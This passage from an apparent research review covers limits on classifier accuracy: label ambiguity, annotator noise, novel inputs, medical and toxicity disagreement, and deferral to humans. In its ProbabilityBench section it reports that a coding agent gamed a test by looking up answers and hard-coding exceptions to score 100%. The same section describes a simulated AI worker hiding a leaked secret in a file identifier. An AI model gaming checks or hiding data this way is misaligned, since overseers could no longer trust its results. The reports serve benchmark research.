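Suppose the best model has an error of 4%, so R\* lies between 0 and 4%. With ρ = 0.2, the new Bayes error must lie between 10% and 13.2%, and an estimator that returns 8% is penalised. Ushio and colleagues used this test on six data sets and found isotonic regression among the best corrections on most of them. The test cannot detect a wrong estimate that falls within the permitted range, and it assumes that the best model has not overfitted to the test set.

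*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using tasks whose exact probabilities are known. A program generates cases in three simulated worlds, and the model predicts whether a paper will be accepted, an AI worker has leaked a secret, or a company will default on its debts. Fixed rules determine each outcome from a set of factors. The model reads a short memo that reveals only some of these factors, so the same memo can go with different outcomes. The exact probability of an outcome is the share of hidden situations consistent with the memo that lead to it, with each situation weighted by how likely it is.

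In the simplest example, a worker leaks a secret letter half the time by placing it at a certain position in a file's 16-letter identifier. Suppose the memo gives the secret letter, and that letter is at the right position. It would always be there if the worker leaked it, and would be there by chance once in 26 times otherwise, so the probability of a leak is 26/27, or 96%. If the memo only narrows the secret to eight letters, and one of those is at the right position, the probability drops to 26/34, or 76%. Withholding this information raises the Bayes error from 1.9% to 14.5%. The error rises from 3.4% to 10.9% in peer review and from 2.6% to 16.7% in credit risk.

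Dai and colleagues tested the nearest-neighbour bounds on the peer-review and credit tasks. Even with 4,000 cases, the whole estimated range often lay above the true Bayes error, especially when the true error was low. Each memo contains irrelevant details, such as the number of figures in a paper. Leaving these out improved the estimates when the Bayes error was low but did not make them accurate.

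They also compared the probabilities that 16 models gave with the true ones. Eight were general-purpose language models, and eight were *decision models*, which return a probability instead of text. Each model saw 25 example memos with their outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two worlds. Decision models usually gave the most accurate probabilities for their price. All the models cost at most two dollars per million input tokens, so the results are little evidence about more expensive ones.

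The stated probabilities were still fairly inaccurate. In peer review, the average KL divergence of the decision model Jev fell from 0.248 to 0.203 as the number of examples rose from 0 to 50. A model that stated 79% when the true probability was 50% would have a divergence of about 0.2. Over the same range of examples, the divergence of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap general-purpose model, rose from 0.199 to 0.411. This was worse than the roughly 0.36 that a model would score by ignoring the memos and always stating the overall acceptance rate of 24%. In credit risk, however, both models improved with more examples.

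Knowing the true probabilities also makes it possible to spot implausibly high scores. Dai and colleagues gave a coding agent the test answers and asked it to write a program that would maximise accuracy on that test. One program for credit risk looked up the answers and scored 100%, although the highest expected accuracy without them was 97.5%. Measured against the true probabilities, its predictions had an expected accuracy of 96.1%. Another program had eleven exceptions written into its code, so it still scored 100% when the researchers removed the answer file.

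### Ambiguity, carelessness and lack of skill

The uncertainty in ProbabilityBench comes entirely from missing information. Votes from real annotators also reflect haste and ignorance, which is the main objection to estimates based on soft labels. If every Fashion-MNIST image were clear and annotators accidentally put 3.5% of them into the wrong group, the estimated Bayes error would still be 3.5%, about what Ishida and colleagues found. Ishida and colleagues paid workers six or eight cents for ten images and discarded batches finished in under 30 seconds, which would remove only the most obvious carelessness.

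Unskilled annotators can make the estimate too high or too low. If they cannot tell two mushrooms apart, they may split evenly over a photograph that an expert would find clear, which raises the estimate. If they all share the same mistaken belief, they vote unanimously and the photograph adds nothing to the estimate, even if an expert would be very uncertain about it.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) measured how much these problems matter for GoEmotions, whose texts have only 3.4 annotators each on average. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimated Bayes error was 26% without a correction for the small number of annotators and 39% with a strong correction. Inoshita then estimated how often each annotator answered at random, which is possible because each annotator labelled many texts and each text had several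 annotators. Removing this noise reduced the uncorrected estimate from 26% to 20%. The method assumes that an annotator is equally careless on every text, but *Automatic Feasibility Study* notes that people usually make more errors between classes that are hard to tell apart, and these errors look just like ambiguity.

Inoshita estimated the Bayes error from half of each text's annotators and graded a widely used classifier against the other half, so that the same labels weren't used for both. The estimated share of the classifier's error that was unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator. A share above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible one. Inoshita therefore accepts only claims that hold under the most cautious estimator and after allowing for sampling error. The one claim that passed is that at least about 33% of the classifier's error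 on GoEmotions is unavoidable.

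## Evidence from use: errors on familiar and on novel inputs

Inoshita's figure of 33% describes test texts from the same source as the training texts. A system in use also receives novel inputs, and the number of errors they cause depends on how common they are as well as on how badly the system handles them. If a share q of inputs is novel, and the error rates on familiar and novel inputs are e_F and e_N, the overall error rate is

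$$e = (1-q)\,e_F + q\,e_N$$

Suppose 2% of inputs are novel, and a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and 40% of novel ones. Out of 1,000 inputs, it would get 49 of the 980 familiar ones wrong and 8 of the 20 novel ones. A perfect novelty detector would miss 49 of these 57 errors, even though the classifier is eight times as likely to be wrong on a novel input. Familiar and novel inputs produce equal numbers of errors when the novel share of inputs, q, equals e_F/(e_F + e_N), where e_F and e_N are the error rates on familiar and novel inputs. In this example, that share is about 11%.

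At most 49 errors on familiar inputs are due to ambiguity, because that total includes errors on clear inputs and, if the count relies on recorded labels, correct answers marked as wrong. If a third of the 49 were unavoidable, as on GoEmotions, ambiguity would account for 16. That is still twice the number of errors on novel inputs, but a better classifier could in principle avoid the other 33.

### Specialists who disagree about the same image

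Medicine offers the most evidence on how ambiguous familiar inputs are, because researchers often ask several specialists to label the same image. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studied classifiers that choose among 419 skin conditions from three photographs taken with consumer cameras. Each dermatologist had given a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Researchers usually combine such lists by giving a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third of a point for each third place, and so on, then treating the condition with the most points as the right answer.

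In one case, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and four listed haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels. But haemangioma came first or joint first on three lists, and melanoma on only two. The diagnosis that counts as correct therefore depends on how one combines the lists.

Stutz and colleagues instead estimated how likely each condition was to be the top diagnosis, given the lists and an assumption about how reliable the dermatologists were. One classifier, whose top three predictions left out melanoma, scored 0.70 out of 1 on this case under one statistical model and 0.52 under another. A classifier that named both conditions scored nearly 1. The top diagnosis was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of all cases. A classifier's accuracy on the whole test set varied by up to four percentage points depending on which plausible set of labels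 the researchers drew.

Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk removed some of the doubt, but many cases remained uncertain. This uncertainty matters for users because the advice to see a specialist depends mainly on risk level.

Stutz and colleagues' measure mainly captures doubt that asking more dermatologists would remove, so the figure of a quarter does not estimate how many photographs are ambiguous. If six dermatologists split evenly between two diagnoses, nobody can tell which one most dermatologists would choose. If 600 split 330 to 270, the majority's choice is nearly certain, but the photograph is still ambiguous.

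Biopsies allow a different test, because they can show what a lesion was even when the image cannot. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five kinds of neural network on a public collection of magnified images of skin lesions, and tested each network only on images it had not trained on. All five misclassified the same 823 images. If each network's errors had fallen at random, all five would have misclassified between zero and three of the same images. The images came from the same collection as the training data, so these were errors on familiar inputs. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of them, because among the 254 misclassified images whose label source the researchers could trace, a tissue examination had confirmed 245 of the labels.

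They then showed 190 of the difficult images, and 80 that every network had classified correctly, to six dermatologists with more than 20 years of experience. The dermatologists' majority diagnosis was right for 30% of the difficult images and 66% of the others.

This gap overstates how ambiguous the difficult images are, because of how the researchers selected them. Suppose that out of 100 lesions that look the same, 80 are harmless moles and 20 are melanomas. Good networks will classify all 100 lesions as moles, so only the 20 melanomas end up in the difficult group. Dermatologists who also make the best possible guess will get all 20 wrong, although the same guess is right for 80% of lesions that look like this.

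Agreement among the dermatologists is better evidence, since it does not depend on the labels. It was 0.28 for the difficult images and 0.46 for the others, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The doctors disagreed more about the difficult images, but they also disagreed quite often about the images that every network got right. They had trouble diagnosing 18 of the 270 images because of blur or other quality problems, and a new photograph might have resolved some of those cases.

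Poor images are probably much more common when patients take the pictures themselves. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started from 716 cases that three dermatologists had reviewed. All three considered the photographs good enough to assess in only 318 cases. The benchmark leaves out the other 398, so its results don't measure how well the models handle many of the pictures that users of a skin-checking app would send.

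*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that tissue examination achieves only moderate agreement in dermatology, although doctors treat it as the gold standard. The paper argues that reducing such disagreement to one label biases tests against models that express uncertainty.

For example, suppose two of three experts call a lesion malignant, and a cautious model gives malignancy a probability of 67% while an overconfident one gives it 99%. If the majority label is treated as correct, the loss (−ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the label) is 0.40 for the cautious model and 0.01 for the overconfident one. Averaged over all three experts' labels, the loss is 0.64 for the cautious model and 1.54 for the overconfident one, so the cautious model now scores better.

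*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) estimates how likely an AI system's decision on a breast-cancer slide is to agree with that of a qualified reader who did not take part in the study. This avoids assuming that each slide has a single true label. Agreement may be a fairer target than accuracy when qualified readers disagree, but measuring it cannot reveal an error that the AI system and most readers share.

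Disagreement can also carry medical information. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, compared the outlines that different people drew around the same lesions. How well the outlines agreed was associated with whether the lesion was malignant, which is consistent with malignant growths often having irregular or unclear borders. The researchers also predicted the agreement from the image alone, with an average error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical outlines). A program can therefore learn to recognise images that annotators disagree on, if its developers have several annotations per image to train it on.

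### Comments that divide readers

People disagree even more about what counts as abuse or misinformation. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, published 1.8 million online comments, each rated as toxic or not by four to ten people. Developers normally test a classifier against the majority rating. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) asked in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* how often individual raters would agree with the classifier's decisions.

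Some disagreement comes from slips, so Gordon and colleagues looked at people who had rated the same comment twice. If each rating has a probability p of differing from the person's settled opinion, the two ratings differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For comments on which between 55% and 60% of ratings agreed, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which gives p = 0.18. When six of ten ratings called a comment toxic, the researchers therefore estimated that 54% of the ratings were settled opinions that it was toxic, 28% were settled opinions that it was not, and 18% were slips.

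They then imagined a classifier that always gives the majority's answer. It would get a perfect score on a standard test. The table shows how often it would match individual ratings on four other tasks, before and after the correction for slips.

| Task | All ratings | Corrected for slips |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an article is credible | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Rating adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
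| Identifying small photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Choosing the right sense of a word | 98.7% | 99.7% |

If the correction is right, no classifier that gives one answer per article could match more than 63% of people's opinions about credibility, even if none of the articles were unusual. However, the 9% of opinions that still disagree in CIFAR-10H must include many mistakes and guesses about blurred pictures, because a classifier has reached an error of 0.3% on the original CIFAR-10 labels. Gordon and colleagues also checked their correction on comments that the same person had rated at least three times, and it moved the measured accuracy only 27% of the way towards the value based on people's most frequent answers. The correction probably leaves some noise in the other tasks too.

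On the toxic comments, a real classifier's AUROC fell from 0.97 against majority labels to 0.73 against individual opinions. The real classifier may still have had avoidable error even though the imaginary one also scored 0.73, because the imaginary one outputs only yes or no. A score that ranked comments by the share of people who object could have a higher AUROC. The two classifiers differ more clearly in precision. When the imaginary classifier called a comment toxic, 77% of individual opinions agreed, compared with 51% for the real one.

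Professional moderators also disagree with each other. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of a popular Reddit forum in which moderators disagreed on 29% of removed posts. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85% of comments. That figure is less informative than it looks because it also counts differences in whether participants were comfortable seeing a comment on any platform.

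### Performance in new places

Researchers often measure the error rate on novel inputs with test data from places, years or people that do not appear in the training data. *WILDS* (2020) collects benchmarks of this kind, including images of wheat fields in new countries, satellite images from later years, and product reviews by new reviewers.

WILDS deliberately includes data on which standard models performed much worse after the change. It also describes real changes that caused no large drop in performance, but leaves them out of the collection. The collection is useful for testing methods meant to cope with change, but its average drop would overstate the drop when a developer moves a system to a typical new site.

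It is also easy to blame novelty for too much of a drop in accuracy. WILDS gives the example of wheat, which grows more densely in some regions, making individual heads harder for any program to pick out. Suppose a detector trained in Europe misses 10% of the heads in Europe and 30% in North America, a difference of 20 percentage points. If a detector trained on North American fields would still miss 20% of the heads there, only ten of those 20 points are due to novelty. WILDS therefore recommends comparing the two detectors on the same new fields, although this requires labelled examples from each new place, which are often scarce.

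The accounting at the start needs the same correction. If a classifier trained on the novel inputs would still get 15% of them wrong, then three of the eight errors on novel inputs would have happened anyway.

Some of those would be errors on ambiguous inputs. In one product review in the WILDS training data, a customer says that the item works well and was easy to install, but tilts forward a little. The customer gave it four stars, but someone else might have written the same words and given three or five. If a model predicted the wrong number of stars for a similar review by a new reviewer, the benchmark would record an error on a new reviewer, even though the text would be just as ambiguous if that reviewer had appeared in the training data.

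### Reports of harm from medical devices

Test data show how often a model is wrong, but not which errors hurt anyone. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report certain malfunctions, injuries and deaths involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to devices using machine learning.

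Two products accounted for 594 of the reports. One is a blood glucose monitor, and the other identifies microbes by comparing a sample's measurements with a library of known profiles. Most reports about the microbe system describe a wrong identification, and many of these errors seem to come from gaps in the library. An organism missing from the library is a novel input, so novelty does cause errors in use.

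Ambiguity is much harder to find in such records. Babic and colleagues ask what a hospital should report when a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out not to have it. One in five patients with that score should be healthy, so the case alone does not show a malfunction. If the device gave the same score to 100 patients and only 30 had the disease, it would clearly be faulty, but the reporting system handles one event at a time. Somebody can name a gap in a library as the fault in a report, but an unclear scan that led to a reasonable but wrong answer may never be reported. Counting reports by cause would therefore make novelty look more important than it is.

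The records have other weaknesses. All 943 reports omit the location of the event, and 32% omit the date. According to the two reports classified as deaths, neither death was related to the device. In another case, a heart analysis missed a problem because of a human analyst's mistake. Nobody knows how often people used each device, so we cannot calculate an error rate from the number of reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled, but these percentages don't measure how often the devices made mistakes.

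The standard codes also do not separate unclear inputs from unfamiliar ones. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used a scheme with 27 main categories of device problem, and one of them covers all faults in software and AI systems. An analyst who wanted to make the distinction would have to read the descriptions, and would often need the original scan and the training data as well.

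Many reported events fit neither description. Babic and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of 266 events reported from 2015 to 2021. It found that user errors were especially likely to cause harm, and that 82% of the problems concerned the data reaching the program, such as scans that stopped halfway or partly cut-off images. A cut-off image might be novel, ambiguous or both, but the cause is a faulty machine, and repairing the machine is a better remedy than changing the classifier.

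### The crash in Tempe

Investigators sometimes obtain far more detail about a single accident. On 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the system's classifications in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

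| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
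| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changing labels look like a case of ambiguity, since a person pushing a bicycle has features of two of the system's classes. But the uncertainty about the label need not have mattered, because a car should avoid a pedestrian, a bicycle and an unknown object alike. It became dangerous because the system discarded an object's previous positions whenever its classification changed, so it could not determine that the woman was crossing the road.

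The designers had also not planned for this situation. The system did not assume that pedestrians away from a crosswalk had any particular goal. It could predict a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did here. The investigators' report does not give the number of people pushing bicycles in the training data, so we cannot tell whether the woman was a novel input for the classifier or a familiar one that it handled badly.

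The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber, worried about false alarms, had designed it to then wait one second before braking, and relied on the human operator to intervene. The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour and, within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, needed roughly 42 metres to stop. At that speed, it covered 42 metres in 2.1 seconds. If the system had correctly predicted the woman's path when it first classified her as a bicycle, the car would have had just enough time to stop.

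The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture, including its failure to guard against operators' inattention. Uber later changed the system so that an object keeps its history when its classification changes. That fix would help with both ambiguous and unfamiliar objects, so Uber did not need to decide which the pedestrian had been.

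### Why rare novel inputs may still matter most

The comparison so far counts every error equally. In the example with 49 familiar errors and 8 novel ones, the two groups do equal harm if an error on a novel input is, on average, about six times as harmful as one on a familiar input. That is plausible in some settings. A self-driving car that misjudges an unfamiliar obstacle may kill someone, whereas a content filter's mistake about a borderline comment often causes little more than a complaint. It is less clear in medicine, since the photograph that divided the six dermatologists was of a familiar kind and one of the possible diagnoses was melanoma.

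Novel inputs also tend to arrive together. Suppose a clinic sends a classifier 1,000 images a month for a year, and 2% are novel in every month except one, when a new scanner makes half of them novel. With the same error rates as before, the classifier makes 564 errors on familiar images and 288 on novel ones over the year. Novel images account for a third of all errors instead of a seventh, and 200 of the errors on novel images occur in the month with the new scanner, when staff may not yet know that anything has changed.

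Something similar happened at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when alerts from a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, more than doubled in the weeks after the first COVID-19 patients entered hospital. The virus had made it hard for the program to recognise bacterial sepsis. An average over the preceding years would not have predicted this. The best argument for novelty detection, even where novel inputs cause few errors in a normal month, is that a sudden rise in novelty scores can alert staff to a new scanner or a new disease before anyone has checked any labels.

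Errors on familiar inputs can also be correlated, though in a different way. Cino and colleagues' five networks all misclassified the same 823 images, so a hospital that used the networks to check one another would have had no right answer for any of those images.

### Inputs that are rare but not new

The division into familiar and novel inputs leaves out a large middle ground. Many kinds of input appear in the training data only once or a few times, such as an ultrasound image showing an uncommon implant. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), by Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, studied how much networks depend on such examples. They estimated the influence of a training example i on a test example z as

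$$P(\text{right on } z \text{ with } i \text{ in training}) - P(\text{right on } z \text{ without } i)$$

If networks recognise a certain implant 70% of the time when one particular image is in the training data and 30% of the time when it is not, the influence of that image is 0.4. Feldman and Zhang found that networks memorise outliers and mislabelled examples, but also examples that considerably improve accuracy on similar-looking test images. They take this as support for the *long tail theory* that a network must memorise the labels of rare examples to do well on data with many rare kinds of input.

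Whether these inputs count as novel depends on the score used. If the training data contain one image of the implant, the next such image may count as familiar under a score based on the single nearest neighbour, but as novel under one based on the tenth nearest. The risk of memorising a wrong label is also greater, because no other examples of the implant can correct it.

The split of errors between familiar and novel inputs can change with where one draws the line between the two. Suppose 80 of the 980 familiar inputs in the original example are of rare kinds, and the classifier is wrong on 20 of them. Counting those 80 as familiar gives 49 errors on familiar inputs and 8 on novel ones, while counting them as novel gives 29 and 28. The classifier and its mistakes are the same in both cases, so claiming that most errors are on familiar inputs means little without stating how many similar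 training examples make an input familiar.

### The missing measurement

No study seems to have measured how the errors of a system in use divide fully among ambiguous inputs, wrong labels, clear familiar inputs and novel inputs. The panel that sorted ViT-3B's mistakes on ImageNet came fairly close, but the benchmark's images mostly resemble the training data. Studies of specialists show that familiar images can be ambiguous, but do not count how many unfamiliar images arrive. Tests such as those in WILDS fix the share of novel inputs in advance, and incident reports omit nearly all cases where nothing visibly went wrong.

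To measure how errors divide between familiar and novel inputs, researchers would have to draw inputs at random from everyday use, including those the system got right. Several specialists would label each input without seeing the system's answer, and a later biopsy or other follow-up would establish the outcome where possible. The researchers would also need the training data, to count the examples similar to each input. Retraining the system with more data of the same kind, and then with data from the new sources, would show which errors each addition removes.

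Such a study would have to be large. At the rates in the original example, a random sample of 1,000 inputs would contain about eight errors on novel inputs, and the count could easily be four or twelve by chance. To measure well what share of errors fall on novel inputs, specialists would have to review many thousands of cases, most of which the system would have gotten right.

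## Trials of handing over and of asking for clarification

Detecting the cases a system is likely to get wrong reduces errors only if whoever then handles them gets fewer wrong. Suppose a classifier handles 1,000 cases, 900 of them clear and 100 ambiguous. It gets 2% of the clear cases and 40% of the ambiguous ones wrong, for 18 + 40 = 58 errors. Its developers add a detector that picks out the 100 ambiguous cases and hands them to a specialist. If the specialist sees only the same inputs and also gets 40% of them wrong, 58 errors remain. If the specialist can order a further test and then gets only 5% wrong, the total falls to 18 + 5 = 23. But if the developers instead use a novelty detector that selects none of the 100, the total stays at 58, however good the specialist's test is.

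Chow's rule does not capture this, because it gives handing over a fixed cost, as if the clerk who receives a digit never made a mistake. Let m(x) be the classifier's chance of error on an input x, and h(x) the helper's. Handing the case over, or *deferral*, is worthwhile when

$$m(x) - h(x) > t$$

where t is again the cost of the helper's time divided by the cost of an error. With t = 0.1, the nearly closed 4 should not go to a clerk who has only the same scan, because both m and h are 0.5 and the difference is zero. If the clerk can phone the person who wrote the digit, h drops almost to zero, and the call is worth making even at four times the price.

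### Second opinions and deferral in medicine

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained networks to predict which patients doctors would disagree about. They used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors grade on a five-point scale for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. They compared training a network to predict the disagreement directly with training a classifier to predict the spread of grades and then calculating the disagreement from its output. The direct method had a slightly higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.77), and the gap was wider when large disagreements counted for more (0.75 against 0.71).

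Their explanation is that the doctors also knew things about the patient that the photograph did not show. In the earlier example of two bell curves with means −1 and +1, suppose the doctors see x but the network sees only its size, not its sign. Both classes are equally likely at every size, so a classifier looks equally uncertain about every input. But the doctors split evenly when x is 0 and disagree only 0.5% of the time when x is 3. A network trained on their disagreements can learn this difference from the size alone.

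The same example shows that predicted disagreement among doctors is a poor guide to which cases the network should hand over. Sending the doctors the case with x = 3 reduces the chance of error from 50% to 0.25%, but sending them the case with x = 0 leaves it at 50%. When doctors disagree on a case, one doctor's opinion is not enough, and another doctor with the same information may not settle it either.

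Discussion between doctors might settle some of them. For a smaller set of photographs, Raghu and colleagues had many individual grades for each image, plus a consensus grade that three doctors agreed on after discussing the case. The best direct predictor had an AUROC of 0.81 for identifying images where the majority of individual grades differed from the consensus, compared with 0.79 for the best classifier-based score. Raghu and colleagues did not measure how many wrong diagnoses a second opinion would have corrected.

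*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a deferral system that comes closer to estimating m − h. It is designed to work with any diagnostic model that gives a confidence score. CoDoC learns from past cases with known outcomes how often the model and the clinicians were right at each level of model confidence. It then defers to the clinicians at the levels where they were right more often. The table gives sensitivity (the share of sick people correctly flagged) followed by specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared), both in percent.

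| Screening task | Clinicians | Model alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, UK | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| Mammograms, first US collection | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 56.9 / 87.5 |
| Mammograms, second US collection | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Chest X-rays for tuberculosis, system 3 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |
| Chest X-rays for tuberculosis, system 4 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 91.9 / 67.9 | 90.6 / 70.8 |

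In the UK, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements, CoDoC would have reduced the number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. In the first US collection, the radiologists had more information than the model because they also saw three-dimensional images. The second US collection had only about 30 cancers in its test set, so its sensitivities are rough estimates. All these results come from simulations on past records, and radiologists might have read an image differently if they had known it was difficult for the model.

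The tuberculosis results show a limit of deferral. The task was to decide from a chest X-ray who needed a sputum test, using data from nearly 24,000 people at three screening centres in Dhaka. CoDoC clearly improved three of five commercial systems, but for the two most accurate, including system 4, it gained specificity only by giving up some sensitivity. Dvijotham and colleagues then trained CoDoC on the test data itself and allowed it up to ten separate ranges of confidence in which to defer. It still did hardly better than either system alone, so no deferral rule based on those confidence scores could have helped much. The radiologists were less accurate than these two systems and were looking at the same X-rays, whereas finding out whether a doubtful patient has tuberculosis takes a sputum test.

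A less accurate helper can still be useful if it is better on the cases handed over. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested this on chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. The model alone was right on 84.7% of X-rays and physicians alone on 80.8%. When the model went first and passed on the X-rays it was uncertain about, accuracy was 86.9%. It was 82.4% when physicians went first and passed their uncertain ones to the model. The model could decide up to 79% of cases itself. If physicians took the other 21%, their accuracy on those must have been about ten percentage points higher than the model's would have been. The overall gain of 2.2 points is smaller than the margins of error, which are three or four points.

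Accuracy alone does not show how much work a method leaves to people. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two methods for detecting fluid around the lungs. Both reached an F1 score of 0.96, but one deferred 69% of patients, while the other, which also accounted for the uncertainty of the diagnosis, deferred 36%.

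Breast screening programmes often combine a second look with a new measurement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German programme, where a mammogram goes to a conference of radiologists if either of two radiologists finds it suspicious. If the conference still finds it suspicious, the woman returns for ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging or other tests. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, readers first made their decision without seeing the AI tool's output. If they cleared a woman the tool had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the same mammogram with the tool's suspicious regions marked.

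Newer trials of AI in breast screening test whole workflows, so they cannot show whether the software picks out the ambiguous images. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published from 2015 to 2025, found randomised evidence that AI substantially reduces radiologists' workload without lowering the number of cancers detected. Only one randomised trial had shown an increase in cancers detected. No trial yet had results on deaths or on cancers that appear between screenings, which would help show what the new workflow misses.

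### Robots that ask in novel states and in risky ones

Some robots have separate triggers for novelty and for likely failure. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, taught a simulated robot arm to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The robot learned by imitating a person who could take over by remote control. It asked that person to take over in two situations:

- The state looked novel. The robot had five networks, trained on different samples of the demonstrations, and treated a state as novel if their proposed actions differed widely.
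- The state looked risky. Another network estimated the robot's chance of finishing the task from there, and a low estimate triggered a request.

The risk trigger is for familiar states where small mistakes matter, such as when the ring is touching the side of the cylinder. These states need not be ambiguous. The person sees the same scene as the robot but is better at the movement, so the robot's error is avoidable and handing over works.

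Hoque and colleagues then removed each trigger in turn. They also tested a second task, stacking one block on another.

| Triggers | Ring: successes without help, of 100 | Ring: successes with help, of 20 | Requests in those 20 attempts | Ring: human actions in the training data | Blocks: successes without help, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and risk | 73 | 20 | 27 | 6,840 | 52 |
| Risk only | 49 | 12 | 12 | 5,242 | 8 |
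| Novelty only | 49 | 18 | 30 | 3,623 | 31 |

Removing either trigger made the trained robot perform worse when acting alone. However, the robot learned from every takeover, and the versions with one trigger collected fewer human actions, so some of the difference may come from having less training data rather than from the choice of states.

When help was available, the robot with only the novelty trigger succeeded 18 times out of 20, too close to 20 to show that the risk trigger mattered at that stage. The robot with only the risk trigger asked for help much less often and failed eight times. A likely reason is that the network that estimates risk is unreliable in states unlike those it was trained on. Hoque and colleagues therefore rely on it only in familiar states.

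Novelty probably matters more for a robot than for a program that classifies scans, because a robot's small mistake can move it into a position that no demonstration covered, while misclassifying one scan does not change the next.

### Robots that ask what an instruction means

A person who gives an unclear instruction usually knows what they meant, so they are the ideal person to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system for such cases. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, a language model lists four possible actions. The system adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model gives each option a probability.

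Ren and colleagues used conformal prediction to decide when the robot should ask for clarification. They collected 400 example tasks with the intended action marked and looked at the probability the model had given that action. They set a threshold that this probability would exceed in a chosen share of tasks, such as 85%. In a new task, the robot keeps every option above the threshold and asks if more than one remains. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, it asks which bowl to use if the plastic one gets 0.5 and the metal one 0.35, but picks up the plastic bowl without asking if they get 0.9 and 0.05.

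In a real kitchen, a mobile robot completed 51% of its tasks when it never asked and 76% with KnowNo, which asked in 67% of tasks. A robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences went from 38% to 74%, but it needed help at least once in 92% of attempts. The rates of asking for help are high partly because the researchers chose unclear instructions. A simpler rule, which added up the model's raw probabilities until they reached a target, did about as well in the kitchen (75%) but asked in 81% of tasks.

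The method guarantees that the robot will choose the intended action at the target rate on average, whatever language model it uses. With a worse model, the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced the kitchen robot's model with GPT-3.5, the system needed help in 86% of tasks. But the guarantee requires new tasks to come from the same source as the 400 examples, so it does not cover novel kinds of task. It also depends on the person always answering correctly. If the person gave a wrong answer to one question in ten, the kitchen robot could fail on up to seven more tasks in every hundred.

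### Clarifying questions for language models

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, measured how much clarification could help with medical questions. They had GPT-4o rewrite multiple-choice exam questions to make them vaguer. One original question describes a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has had burning on urination for a day, and gives her temperature and physical examination results. The vague version describes only a pregnant woman who has worsening pain when urinating and otherwise seems generally okay. They used a small probe on the answering model's internal activations to detect questions that were too vague to answer. For those questions, they gave the model the original version, as though the user had supplied the missing details.

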